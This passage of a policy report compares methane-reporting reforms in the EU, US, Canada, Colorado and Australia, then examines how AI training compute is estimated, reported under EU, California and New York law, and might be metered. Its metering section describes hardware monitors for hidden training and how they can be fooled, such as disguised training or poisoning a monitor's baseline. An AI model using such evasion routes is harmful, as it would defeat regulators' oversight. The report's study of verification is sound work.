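| Importers show that newer contracts comply | Annual report after the duty begins | One-year delay | By 31 May 2031 | By May 2030 |
| First methane-intensity reports | 5 August 2028 | 5 August 2029 | 5 August 2031 | 5 August 2030 |
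| EU operators' verified site-level reports for assets they operate | 5 February 2027 | No change proposed | February 2030 | Not among the postponed duties |

January 2029 and May 2030 are the dates for two steps of the same duty. Importers report by 31 May each year, so the equivalence rules presumably apply to 2029, and importers show that they complied in the report due in May 2030.

The deal may also delay the limit on methane intensity by one year, from August 2030 to August 2031. Votemap's *Deferral of obligations under the Methane Emissions Regulation*, an AI-written summary of the vote, lists this delay, but the Council of the EU mentions only the two-year delays in its announcement.

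Parliament approved the deal on 26 November with 31 abstentions. The centre-right European People's Party (EPP) cast the most votes in favour, but Votemap calculates that the deal would have failed without the votes of three parties to the EPP's right. The Socialists mostly voted against it, as did all 45 Greens who voted. Jutta Paulus, who negotiated for the Greens, accused the EU of "bowing to the fossil fuel lobby and the Trump administration". Euronews' *EU delays methane rules in latest retreat from Green Deal* (2026) also mentions pressure from the fossil fuel industry, as well as concerns about energy security and affordability. Both influences were present, and the public record doesn't show which of them lengthened the delay from one year to two.

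The Council must formally adopt the amendment and, as of early December 2026, does not appear to have done so. It expects the amendment to enter into force before the end of the year. If that doesn't happen, the original duty begins on 1 January 2027.

The postponement does not cover the annual supplier reports under Article 27, so importers' next reports should be due on 31 May 2027. The cut-off for contracts also remains 4 August 2024. A company that signed in September 2024 expecting a 2027 deadline now has two more years to find compliant fuel, but its contract is still under the strict duty.

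Under the deal, importers must first show equivalence in May 2030. The original timetable would probably have required them to do so in May 2028 and again in May 2029, but the Commission had already recommended that governments suspend penalties for both years. The new date falls just after that suspension ends. Where a government would have followed the recommendation, the deal gives importers little extra protection from fines, but it does make their legal position clear. The EU loses two rounds of evidence about how producers measure their methane.

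The Commission must also review the regulation by 1 January 2028, a year before the postponed duties begin. It will assess whether there are enough verifiers, how well the rules work, how far they reduce emissions from imports, and how they affect energy supply. The review will also give companies that want another delay an opportunity to ask for one.

### What exporters did before the delay

Many companies that supply Europe joined the UN's OGMP 2.0 partnership before the equivalence test could affect any cargo. When the EU adopted the regulation in 2024, the partnership already had over 115 members, which accounted for more than 35% of world oil and gas production and over 70% of LNG flows. By October 2026 it had 163 members, which accounted for 43% of production. The later growth is consistent with producers preparing for the EU's test, since reporting at OGMP 2.0's Level 5 is one way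 to pass it.

However, the high share of LNG in 2024 suggests that much of the industry had other reasons to join, or acted on the prospect of a law. The Commission proposed the regulation in 2021, so companies had plenty of notice. Investors and customers outside the EU also ask for methane data, so a company that joined in 2023 might well have done so without the regulation.

The timing of QatarEnergy's Gold Standard award is consistent with an exporter of LNG to Europe preparing for 2027, but the award also helps the company with buyers in Asia. Saudi Arabia, by contrast, sells crude oil to Europe but has no production in the partnership.

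There is less evidence about contracts. Importers have to tell their authorities whether they use the European Commission's model clauses, but the Commission issued these only on 20 July 2026, in its *Commission Recommendation on optional model clauses developed pursuant to Regulation (EU) 2024/1787* (2026). Few contracts can have included them before the proposal to delay, less than three months later. The clearest reported effect is that some companies held back from signing contracts, which importers complained about. This suggests that the companies took the rule seriously, but it doesn't show whether any producer improved its measurements.

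Outsiders will find it hard to learn more from the importers' filings, because authorities must keep equivalence and intensity information confidential. The partnership's annual figures may be a better test. UNEP made its 2027 forecast before the EU agreed to the delay. If producers that sell to Europe now fall behind that forecast while similar producers elsewhere keep up, the deadline was probably driving some of their work.

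## Did outside evidence cause the change? A comparison of governments

The dates don't fit very well with the idea that governments began to require measurement because scientists showed the old figures were too low. In the US, the new facility rule came six years after the 2018 assessment by Alvarez and colleagues, and the EPA then proposed to suspend the rule while researchers were still finding large gaps between measured and reported emissions. The EU adopted its law without knowing how wrong its own inventories were. Canada, Colorado and Australia faced versions of the same problem and responded differently, so comparing them helps to separate the effect of evidence from that of money, trade and politics.

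### Canada corrects its inventory

Federal scientists supplied some of the evidence against Canada's own figures. *Eight-Year Estimates of Methane Emissions from Oil and Gas Operations* (Chan, Worthy and colleagues, 2020) found that operations in western Canada emitted nearly twice as much methane as the inventories showed. "I do think the inventory numbers are going to come up," Worthy told The Canadian Press that November (Weber, 2020). The inventory numbers rose about three and a half years later.

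Meanwhile, aerial surveys showed where the missing methane came from. In British Columbia, Tyner and Johnson (2021) estimated emissions at 1.6 to 2.2 times the federal inventory. Their aircraft detected fewer sources than ground crews had found with infrared cameras, but these sources were larger and of different types. That autumn, a Carleton University team with federal and provincial funding surveyed 60% of the province's active facilities and 10% of its active wells. The team found about three times the reported emissions, and compressors, tanks and unlit flares accounted for much of the difference, according to Environment and Climate Change Canada's *Technical overview of changes to British Columbia’s oil and gas methane emissions* (2024).

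In 2023 the Office of the Auditor General of Canada criticised the environment department for studying better data without putting the results into its model, and the department agreed to use measurements. The audit may have added pressure, but it can't have started the change, because the department had already announced in the 2022 edition of the inventory that it planned to use atmospheric data.

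The department carried out the plan in the 2024 edition. According to Canada Gazette's *Regulations Amending the Regulations Respecting Reduction in the Release of Methane* (2025), the department's estimate of oil and gas methane emissions in 2012 rose from 60.5 to 84.3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Converting methane at 28 times carbon dioxide instead of 25 would by itself have raised the old figure to 67.8 million. The other 16.5 million tonnes, about 70% of the increase, came mainly from measurement.

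Canada follows the same UN reporting rules that make it hard for the EPA to use aerial surveys. It dealt with them by using surveys that identified individual sources, and by estimating earlier years from facility counts and production. But Canada has robust data of this kind only from 2020 on. The department warned that its figures for British Columbia before 2020 were probably too low, which would understate the province's progress.

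Canada may have moved faster than the US partly because the inventory's critics and compilers worked in the same department, although they had long worked separately. *Hybrid Framework for Tracking Canada's Oil and Gas Methane Emissions* describes a later paper as the first in Canada that the two groups wrote together.

Canada barely changed companies' own reporting duties. When it tightened its methane rules in December 2025, environmental groups asked for a measurement-based monitoring system. The department declined, saying it was already collecting such data for the inventory. From 2028 most operators will have to inspect their sites, repair leaks and keep records, but they won't have to file regular emissions reports. Operators of low-emission facilities, such as production sites that lose less than 0.2% of their gas, can instead choose to use a monitoring system and file an annual report.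 Canada therefore corrected its national inventory but left company reports mostly alone, whereas the EPA rewrote the rules for company reports and left most of the gap in the US inventory.

Evidence did affect some details of the Canadian rules. Companies wanted to drop a yearly inspection by an independent auditor, but the department kept the inspection because outside inspectors had found more leaks than operators' own crews. When companies complained about the cost of monthly screening, however, the department let them use instruments that detect leaks of 10 kilograms an hour instead of 1.

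### Two sets of figures for Alberta

Alberta emitted 67% of Canada's oil and gas methane in 2024, according to *Canada’s methane policy is only as strong as Alberta’s* (2026) by the Pembina Institute, a clean-energy think tank. Pembina also reported in *Alberta methane data dramatically underestimates emissions levels* (2026) that the federal inventory put the province's emissions at almost twice the level in Alberta's own model, which relied mainly on company reports. Emissions fell 35% between 2014 and 2023 by the federal estimate and 52% by the provincial one.

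An inventory that always misses the same leaks can produce this kind of disagreement. If actual emissions fell from 100 units to 65, but the inventory left out 30 units of leaks in both years, it would show a drop from 70 to 35, or 50% instead of 35%.

In November 2026, Alberta announced a 62% cut in methane emissions, calculated with an updated method (Government of Alberta, *Alberta outpaces methane emission reduction targets*, 2026). The figure matters because, under the March *Agreement in principle* (Government of Canada), the new federal rules would not apply in Alberta if the province's own approach cuts methane by 75% from 2014 levels by 2035. The national target is a 75% cut from 2012 levels by 2030. The two governments plan to pay jointly for an independent assessor, which suggests that neither wants to rely on the other's figures. They were still negotiating in mid-November.

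### Colorado checks its limits

In 2021 Colorado set limits on the greenhouse gases that oil and gas operators may emit per unit of production. In July 2023 it adopted a second rule, requiring operators to use direct measurement when calculating their emissions. ECOS's *Colorado Adopts First-of-Its-Kind Measures to Verify Oil, Gas GHG Emissions* reports that Martha Rudolph, the hearing officer, said the state wanted to make sure "the industry is meeting its regulatory obligations". Clean Air Task Force's *Colorado passes ambitious, first-of-its-kind intensity verification rule for oil and gas production* (2023) gives the same reason.

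Neither account mentions a scandal over Colorado's own figures. The large aerial studies came out after the rule, and in Colorado they found no shortfall in some areas and a very high loss rate in the Piceance basin. The commissioners may have read the earlier national studies. But the state already had a legal limit, which is hard to enforce if nobody trusts the emissions figure.

According to IEA's *Colorado Oil and Gas Methane Intensity Verification Protocol*, operators can either apply default factors that the state derives from region-wide measurement campaigns or run their own measurement programme. Under the *State-Only Greenhouse Gas Intensity Program for Oil and Natural Gas Upstream Segment*, an operator that chooses its own programme needs a good reason and the state's approval to go back to the defaults. This makes it harder to pick whichever method gives the lower number each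 year, although operators with clean sites still have more reason than others to measure. Operators have to file a verification every June from 2024 to 2031.

Colorado went further in September 2026, when it tightened its methane standards and decided to phase out 94,000 gas-driven pneumatic controllers by 2029, as Oil & Gas Watch's *Colorado adopts groundbreaking rules on methane pollution from oil & gas* (2026) reports. Its general greenhouse gas reporting rule refers to a fixed version of the federal methods, so it would survive a federal repeal. But according to Beveridge & Diamond, Colorado accepted late reports in 2026 because the EPA's electronic filing system was out of date for most companies and the state had finished only one of its replacement forms.

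### Australia and its coal mines

The most striking evidence in Australia concerned coal. Sadavarte and colleagues (2021) used TROPOMI satellite data to estimate that six Queensland mines emitted about 570,000 tonnes of methane a year. These mines produced 7% of the country's coal, but their estimated emissions equalled 55% of the methane Australia reported for all its coal mining. One open-cut mine, Hail Creek, accounted for about 40% of the six mines' total.

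Operators of open-cut mines could report emissions using a default factor for their state, however gassy their own coal was. In December 2023 the Climate Change Authority, which advises the federal government, recommended phasing this method out, and the government agreed in 2024. Under its timetable, the largest open-cut mines had to stop using default factors in July 2025. Other open-cut mines covered by the Safeguard Mechanism, a scheme that makes large emitters surrender credits if they exceed a limit, had to stop a year later.

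The recommendation came about two years after the satellite paper, and the first deadline about four years after it. However, the law requires a review every five years, and one was due in 2023 anyway. Under the replacement method, operators drill samples of coal and estimate how much gas it holds. This is much more specific than a state average, but it doesn't measure how much methane leaves the mine. The government set up an expert panel to consider measuring these emissions from the air.

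### The five cases side by side

| Government | Contradicting evidence | Main response | Who could compel it | Money tied to the reported number | Later reversed or delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National emissions about 1.5 to 2 times the inventory | Facility reporting rule, 2024 | EPA, under orders from Congress | Charge of $900 to $1,500 a tonne above an allowance | Charge delayed to 2034; suspension of reporting proposed |
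| European Union | Studies from the US and satellites, little on the EU's own gap | Methane Regulation, 2024 | National authorities, under EU law | No charge per tonne; fines for breaking the rules | Importers' duties delayed by two years |
| Canada | Western emissions nearly twice the inventory | Aerial data in the 2024 inventory | Federal environment department | No charge in the methane rules | Inventory change kept; later target for Alberta under negotiation |
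| Colorado | Mixed, and mostly published after the rule | Measurement rule, 2023 | State air quality commission | No charge per tonne, but a legal limit on intensity | No; tightened in 2026 |
| Australia | Satellite estimates for Queensland coal mines | End of default factors for many open-cut mines, from 2025 | Federal government | Credits owed above an emissions limit | Unclear |

### Money, buyers, companies and sensors

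The methane charge best explains when the United States changed its reporting rules. When Congress created the charge, it gave the EPA two years to rewrite its reporting rule, and the EPA met that deadline. The agency then proposed suspending the reports ten weeks after Congress postponed the charge. But its new head had already said he would reconsider the programme, so the change of administration would probably have put it at risk even if Congress had not postponed the charge.

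Colorado, Canada and the EU all acted without a charge. Australia is closer to the American pattern, because a mine that reported too little methane could owe fewer credits. The government had tightened the credit scheme in July 2023, a few months before the Authority's recommendation.

Officials and campaigners often mention foreign buyers. The Canadian government argues that its new rules position the industry well in the EU, Japan and South Korea. EDF's *Taking the Guesswork out of Methane Pollution Reporting* makes a similar case for Colorado's rule. Pottens and Seymour (2026), in *Methane reductions are critical to ensuring Canada’s oil and gas is ready*, point to a joint Japanese and South Korean initiative on methane from liquefied gas. They calculate that gas from British Columbia meets the most common international standard of 0.2%, while Alberta's is at 1.3%.

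Canada's 2025 rules make it hard to fully accept the explanation that governments were following the EU. The rules don't require the measurements a producer needs to pass the EU's equivalence test, which would be a strange omission if access to Europe had been the main aim. The timing fits the explanation only slightly better. Canada corrected its inventory and Colorado adopted its rule before the EU regulation entered into force, although the Commission's proposal had been public since 2021. In the US, the EPA proposed to end most reporting despite exporters' interest in credible data.

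Companies that wanted credible figures also helped. According to Carreras and colleagues, industry and regulators designed the UN partnership together, and the EU then built its law on it. Without that template, EU lawmakers would have had to design the reporting levels themselves, which would probably have taken longer. But company participation doesn't predict what governments do. Partnership members produced 90% of Australia's oil and gas in 2025, 56% of America's and 16% of Canada's, according to The Queenslander, yet it was Canada that put aerial measurements into its national inventory.

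The change probably required better sensors. Canada could assign methane to tanks and flares only once aerial surveys could distinguish between sources, and it had little such data before 2020. This helps explain why no government did the same in 2010, but not why Canada did it and the United States didn't. American researchers had similar aircraft, and by 2021 Rutherford and colleagues had told the EPA which source estimates were too low.

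### What was left for evidence to do

The retreats show that evidence was not sufficient, because the EPA and the EU both backed away while large new surveys were still coming out. Neither had to argue that the old factors were right. The EPA cited savings and the postponed charge, and EU institutions cited energy supply. A study showing that emissions are twice the official figure is no answer to someone who objects to the cost of reporting them. (The EU's retreat is the milder one, since operators inside the EU keep their deadline.)

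Texas and Colorado are a clearer comparison because both are under the same federal law. Texas has no state reporting requirement, despite the fourfold gap in the Permian basin. Colorado requires measurement, even though the contradiction there was weaker. The obvious difference is that Colorado already had emission limits and a political majority willing to enforce them.

The EU required measurement largely without evidence that its own figures were wrong, and Colorado's stated reasons suggest that it did too. Underground coal mines are an older example, because operators monitor methane there to prevent explosions. But every government in this comparison knew about the field studies, and the European Commission cited the American results when it proposed its law.

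Those studies also seem to have influenced what lawmakers asked for. Lawmakers would be unlikely to make a company compare its source-by-source total with a measurement of the whole site unless someone had already found that the two disagree. Canada's choice of tanks, compressors and unlit flares also came directly from the aerial surveys. So outside evidence explains the design of these rules better than it explains whether or when a government adopted them.

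This pattern is consistent with John Kingdon's theory in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that governments act when a recognised problem, a workable solution and a favourable political moment come together. Field studies exposed the problem and later provided part of the solution. In the US, the favourable moment came in 2022 and ended with the next administration. But the theory can fit almost any history after the fact, so the match here is weak support for it.

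### How far five cases can go

The comparison includes these five governments because each made some move towards better data. Apart from a brief look at Texas, it leaves out governments that received the same evidence and did nothing. Including more of them would probably make evidence seem less influential. The five also read the same papers and watched each other, so they are not independent tests.

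The delays also depend on the starting point. The American delay is six years counted from the 2018 assessment, but ten counted from the 2014 review by Brandt and colleagues. Canada's is about three and a half years counted from the study by Chan and colleagues, but it ends with a revised inventory, which is much easier to produce than a law. The delays are therefore not comparable enough to rank the governments by speed.

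A better study would cover every large oil and gas producer, record the date of each published contradiction and each rule, and compare governments before and after the evidence arrived. It could also use differences in cloud cover. TROPOMI can't measure methane through cloud, so some countries escape satellite scrutiny for reasons unrelated to their politics. If governments under clear skies tightened their rules sooner than similar governments under cloudy ones, that would be fairly good evidence that outside measurement matters. Similar governments would be hard to find, though, because many of the producers with the clearest skies are Gulf monarchies.

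## How AI training compute is reported and what a metered figure would be

Some AI laws apply only to models whose training took more than a set amount of computation. Developers usually estimate how much they used with a formula, much as oil companies estimated their methane emissions, and a single assumed number can decide the result. But a developer's chips are in a few constantly monitored buildings, so it can know its true figure far more easily than a company with a thousand well sites can.

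Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, such as one addition or one multiplication. An analyst can estimate the total from the model's design or from the chips used to train it.

### Two calculations for one training run

The first calculation needs only two facts about the model:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

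Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, explains where the 6 comes from. For each token, the chips first run the model forwards to make a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter. They then work backwards to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more.

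Take an invented model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 FLOP

The formula leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the texts, but this rarely matters much. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, it gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, while a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25. The error can be larger for models that use only some of their parameters for each token, if the analyst counts all the parameters instead of only the active ones.

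The second calculation starts from the hardware:

Training compute = chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

Peak speed is the most a chip could do according to its manufacturer. Utilisation is the share of that speed the training run actually achieves, which is well below 100% because chips spend a lot of time waiting for data or for each other. Suppose the developer used 20,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP a second, close to that of Nvidia's H100, for 90 days at 40% utilisation:

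20,000 × 10^15 × (7.776 × 10^6 seconds) × 0.40 ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The two results are within 4% of each other, but estimates for real models are often further apart. For 23 models whose developers had published enough to do both calculations, the typical difference was a factor of about 1.4, and earlier work that Erben and colleagues cite found differences of up to a factor of 2. They suggest combining the two estimates with a harmonic mean, which is closer to the lower one. If the estimates were 7 × 10^25 and 1.4 × 10^26, the harmonic mean would be 9.3 × 10^25 and the ordinary average 1.05 × 10^26. California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26, so whether their laws apply could depend on which average is used.

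### Utilisation as the emission factor

In the second formula, chips and hours are the activity data, and utilisation corresponds to an emission factor. Training a language model usually achieves 20% to 60% utilisation, according to Erben and colleagues. For the invented run, that range gives a total of 3.1 × 10^25 to 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and at 65% the total would pass 10^26.

A utilisation of 65% would be unusually high. But if the same chips ran for 120 days, the total would pass 10^26 at about 48% utilisation. An analyst would then conclude that the law covers the model if they assumed 50%, but not if they assumed 45%.

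In its guidelines for general-purpose AI models, the European Commission (2025) works through a similar case. A developer trained an image model for 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's older A100 chips. The Commission assumes 50% utilisation and gets about 10^23 FLOP, which is also the level above which it generally treats a model of this kind as general-purpose. Any utilisation below 46% would have put the total under that level. (The Commission used the example to help choose the threshold, not to classify the model.)

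Outsiders who estimate a developer's compute have to assume the utilisation, but the developer can calculate it from the number of tokens its chips process each second. The invented run processed about 2.57 million tokens a second. At 6 × 5 × 10^11 operations per token, that is 7.7 × 10^18 FLOP a second, or 38.6% of the cluster's peak.

The 38.6% utilisation is itself calculated using the first formula. If the developer puts it into the hardware formula, the number of chips, their speed and the time all cancel out, and the result is exactly 6 × 10^25. The two estimates would therefore agree even if the developer had the number of tokens wrong. The second estimate is an independent check only if the utilisation comes from another source, such as counters on the chips.

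Peak speed can also introduce error, because a chip typically works twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. An analyst who looks up the speed for the wrong format will be off by a factor of two.

### Which operations count

Even with an exact count of operations, reporting a model's training compute requires a rule for which operations to include. Developers run experiments they discard, use one model to write training text for another, and train large "teacher" models so that smaller ones can learn from their output (distillation).

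In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue for counting nearly everything a developer spends on the way to the final system, except existing open resources and work done only to reduce risks to society. Their main worry is distillation, in which one model helps train another. They point out that the widely quoted $6 million budget for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, leaves out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, the more powerful model that helped train it.

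Casper and colleagues credited a draft of the Commission's guidelines with counting teacher models. The final guidelines exclude the compute used to train the teacher but include the compute used to generate training data, even data the developer discards, unless the data is publicly accessible. They also exclude compute used for model evaluations and failed experiments.

Suppose an unreleased teacher model generated part of the hypothetical model's training text. Training the teacher took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and generating the text took another 10^25 FLOP.

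| Counting rule | What it includes | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Casper and colleagues | Teacher, generated text and the model itself | 3.7 × 10^26 |
| European Commission | Generated text and the model itself | 7 × 10^25 |
| Erben and colleagues | The model itself | 6 × 10^25 |

The highest total is about six times the lowest, a much larger difference than the two formulas usually produce. Redrawn boundaries had a similar effect on Eni's reported methane.

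There is a practical case for the narrower rules. Erben and colleagues note that a developer can reuse generated text for many models, and that an auditor can hardly tell which model generated a dataset. But the narrower rules also give developers a reason to shift computation to a teacher model, which may never appear in a filing if the company keeps it for itself.

### Who has to report

Of the three laws that use these thresholds, only the EU's requires a developer to report a number.

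| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Applies from | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Developer reports its compute | Yes, to the Commission | No | No |
| Permitted method | Any, within a 30% margin | Not specified | Not specified |
| Independent check of the figure | Not required | Not required | Not required |

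Under the AI Act, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", which brings extra safety duties. The Commission expects developers to estimate total training compute before the main training run starts. If they expect to pass the threshold, they have two weeks to notify the Commission, with a figure to two significant digits and a description of how they got it.

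Developers may use any method that in their "best judgement" is accurate to within 30%, but they must document their assumptions. A reported 6.2 × 10^25 could therefore stand for anything from 4.3 × 10^25 to 8.1 × 10^25, even though its two digits suggest more precision. The margin matters most just below the EU's threshold of 10^25, where a developer that estimates 8 × 10^24 could be slightly over. Under the guidelines, such a developer should keep monitoring its compute and notify the Commission if the total passes the threshold. The margin makes no difference for the invented run, since utilisation would have to be below 6.5% for the total to fall under the threshold.

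A compute figure that a developer sends before training is a forecast rather than a measurement. A measured figure could come later, in the technical documentation that the developer must keep up to date and give to the EU's AI Office on request. Annex XI of the AI Act, reproduced in the European Union's *AI Act Documents*, requires this documentation to include the computational resources used, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. Erben and colleagues recommended a more detailed notification once training is complete.

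Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer has to work out whether it has passed 10^26 operations, which would make it a "frontier developer" with legal duties. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but the text doesn't mention generated data or teacher models. Developers must publish a transparency report with each new model, covering items such as its release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments, but compute isn't among the listed items for either group.

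New York's amended law, State Senate bill *S. 8828*, uses the same definition. The governor signed it on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Large developers must also file a statement with their names, addresses, owners and contacts. A state office decides what else the statement must contain, so the office could presumably ask for a compute figure.

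The original New York law identified large developers by their spending on compute. The amendment instead uses annual revenue above $500 million, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. Revenue is much easier to check because accountants already audit it. Casper and colleagues had recommended separate thresholds for cost and compute, partly so that one could be used to detect error or fraud in the other.

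### Whether anyone checks the figure

The AI Office can demand information from developers and evaluate their models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The guidelines are not legally binding, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page, but they show how the Commission will enforce the law.

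No independent verifier has to approve the compute figure, although the EU's methane law requires one for every site-level report. The AI Office does not appear to have published any comparison of a developer's compute figure with that developer's chip logs or electricity bills. It may have made one without publishing it, because it must protect companies' confidential data.

Erben and colleagues suggest that the AI Office require both estimates and treat a more than tenfold difference between them as evidence of non-compliance. They acknowledge that this would not detect fraud. A developer that understated both its tokens and its chip-hours would file two low figures that agree. Casper and colleagues would require an itemised report that an auditor can follow, with a calculation for each activity and a justification for each estimate and exemption. That would make a false total harder to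 construct, but the auditor would still rely on the developer's own records.

California and New York have no figure to check. A developer that wrongly decided it was below 10^26 operations would not file, and the state would have to notice the mistake itself. California's technology department has to review its state law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

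### What instruments could read

Metered reporting would mean taking the figure from instruments or logs instead of assumed values. Several kinds of record could contribute.

| Source | What it records | What it misses | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job-scheduler logs and cloud bills | Which chips ran, and for how long | How hard the chips worked | In everyday commercial use |
| Counters on the chips | Activity or operations on each chip | Which operations the law counts | In use for monitoring; security against tampering is a research problem |
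| Electricity meters | Energy or current | The number of operations | Routine for whole sites; experimental for recognising training |
| Network taps | Data entering and leaving a cluster | Computation in other places | Design stage |

A job scheduler, the software that assigns work to chips, logs how long each job ran. Cloud companies keep similar records to bill customers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes these records as the most immediately available way to monitor compute, and *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes that cloud companies use them to estimate how much compute each customer has used.

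The logs of the invented run would record 43.2 million chip-hours. At peak speed, the chips could have performed 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in that time, so the logs alone can't establish that the run stayed below 10^26. They are more useful for ruling out that smaller customers exceeded 10^26. A company that rented 2,000 of the same chips for the same 90 days could not have used more than 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP on them, whatever the workload.

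That ceiling holds only for chips the regulator knows about. A developer may rent from several cloud companies, or it may own its data centre and be the only one with the logs. About three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, which is a further problem for the EU.

Counters on the chips can supply the missing utilisation figure, but what monitoring software calls "utilisation" is often just the share of time in which a chip was doing anything. It can be close to 100% in a run that achieves 40% of peak speed. Erben and colleagues add that when two programs share a chip, the reading can't be divided between them. They also suggest that regulators accept averages, because in a cluster of 100,000 chips some hardware fails about every half hour and a log for each chip would be unwieldy.

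Researchers have also used such readings to distinguish training from other work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports 95% accuracy when the operator cooperates, and notes that nobody had systematically tested the method against operators who disguise their work. Two months later, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) tested a classifier on operators who try to deceive it. This research identifies what a chip was doing, which is a separate task from counting its operations.

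Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, made an early and more ambitious proposal. Software built into the chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's parameters. The developer would keep enough records to prove to an inspector how its training had produced that snapshot, and governments would track chip sales so that nobody could build up a large untracked supply. An inspector could then check the history of a run as well as its total compute, while the developer kept its data and model confidential. But Shavit presented the design as a series of technical problems to solve, including how to prove that a training record is genuine.

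### What electricity can and can't show

Electricity meters are accurate, and they don't depend on the developer's software. If each chip in the invented run drew 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, the site would use about 60 gigawatt-hours in 90 days. To convert that to FLOP, an analyst must multiply it by an assumed number of operations per unit of energy, which serves as another emission factor. Chips draw substantial power even while they wait for data, so two runs with different utilisation could use fairly similar amounts of electricity.

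Erben and colleagues suggest an energy-based estimate as a third figure to compare with the other two. The comparison only works if the energy use was metered. Annex XI of the AI Act lets a developer that doesn't know how much energy it used base the energy figure on its computational resources. A regulator who compared that figure with the compute figure would be checking the compute figure against itself.

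Electric current may be better at showing what kind of work a chip is doing. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used an external coil to record 23.4 hours of the current supplied to a GPU, the type of chip most developers use for training. Kimpson fitted a statistical model to the current during permitted work, which was idling and running finished models, and used it to flag anything that looked different. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. It also detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, usually within a few seconds.

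The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. That is impressive for a laboratory test, but at the same rate, separate monitors on 20,000 chips would raise more than 2,000 false alarms an hour. One alarm is very little evidence for a rate, however, and a real system could combine readings. Kimpson also found that the method can fail without raising an alarm. If the operator trains a model while the inspector is recording the permitted work, the monitor may later classify hidden training as normal.

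### A metered figure for the invented run

The best figure available today would combine the scheduler's logs with the chips' counters. The logs identify the jobs that belong to the model, and the counters give the number of operations in each.

That total would probably be higher than the formula's. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and recalculate them later. If they repeat the whole forward pass, the chips do eight operations per parameter and token instead of six. The counters would then show 8 × 10^25 FLOP for the invented run. The Commission lets developers leave recomputation out, so the EU figure would still be 6 × 10^25.

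California's law doesn't mention recomputation. A run with recomputation that comes to 8 × 10^25 operations by the formula would come to 1.07 × 10^26 on the counters, and a court might have to decide which number the legislature meant. Casper and colleagues would count the repeated operations, because the developer did carry them out. Either rule is workable, but a regulator would have to choose one before using a metered figure to decide whether a model is over the threshold.

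Someone other than the developer would also have to trust the readings. Erben and colleagues note that direct verification would require the authority or a trusted third party to have access to the hardware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that could provide independent evidence by recording the data entering and leaving a cluster, so that both sides can later check the developer's account against the record. The device is still a schematic design, and it is not meant to find undeclared clusters.

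A regulator would have to find those clusters by other means, such as chip sales records, satellite images or a duty to register large sites. The United States briefly had such a duty under a 2023 executive order, which required companies to report clusters with a peak above 10^20 FLOP per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The cluster in the invented run has a peak of 2 × 10^19 FLOP per second, a fifth of that threshold, so its owner would not have had to report it.

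## Would outside contradiction of compute claims lead to metered reporting?

No outsider appears to have shown that an AI company understated the compute used for a particular model. Methane researchers could measure the gas that companies were reporting, but outside researchers of AI compute mostly measure buildings, and one building can be used to train several models and serve millions of customers at the same time.

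### Counting fans from above

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing behind AI, publishes estimates for individual data centres. Its analysts find a site through news, company announcements or satellite images, then look for cooling units, backup generators and an electrical substation. Chips turn their electricity into heat, so the cooling equipment gives a rough idea of how much power the site can use:

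IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity the computing equipment draws. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. At a Google data centre in Omaha, the analysts counted seven cooling towers and estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling, which almost exactly matched the capacity in a permit. They then calculate the number of chips at a site by dividing its power by the power each chip needs.

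Epoch estimates a data center's power much as emission-factor inventories estimate methane, by counting equipment and multiplying by a typical value for its type. Misidentifying the type can make the estimate badly wrong. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. It now thinks 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

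Permits help because local governments often publish the number and size of a site's backup generators, but they show what a company planned, which may differ from what it built. Outside observers also miss some sites entirely. As of 3 December 2026, Epoch estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

Chip sales offer a supply-side check on compute claims. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* has its firmest estimates for Nvidia, which reports its computing revenue, and its weakest for Amazon's Trainium chips. But sales show who bought the chips rather than who uses them, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs.

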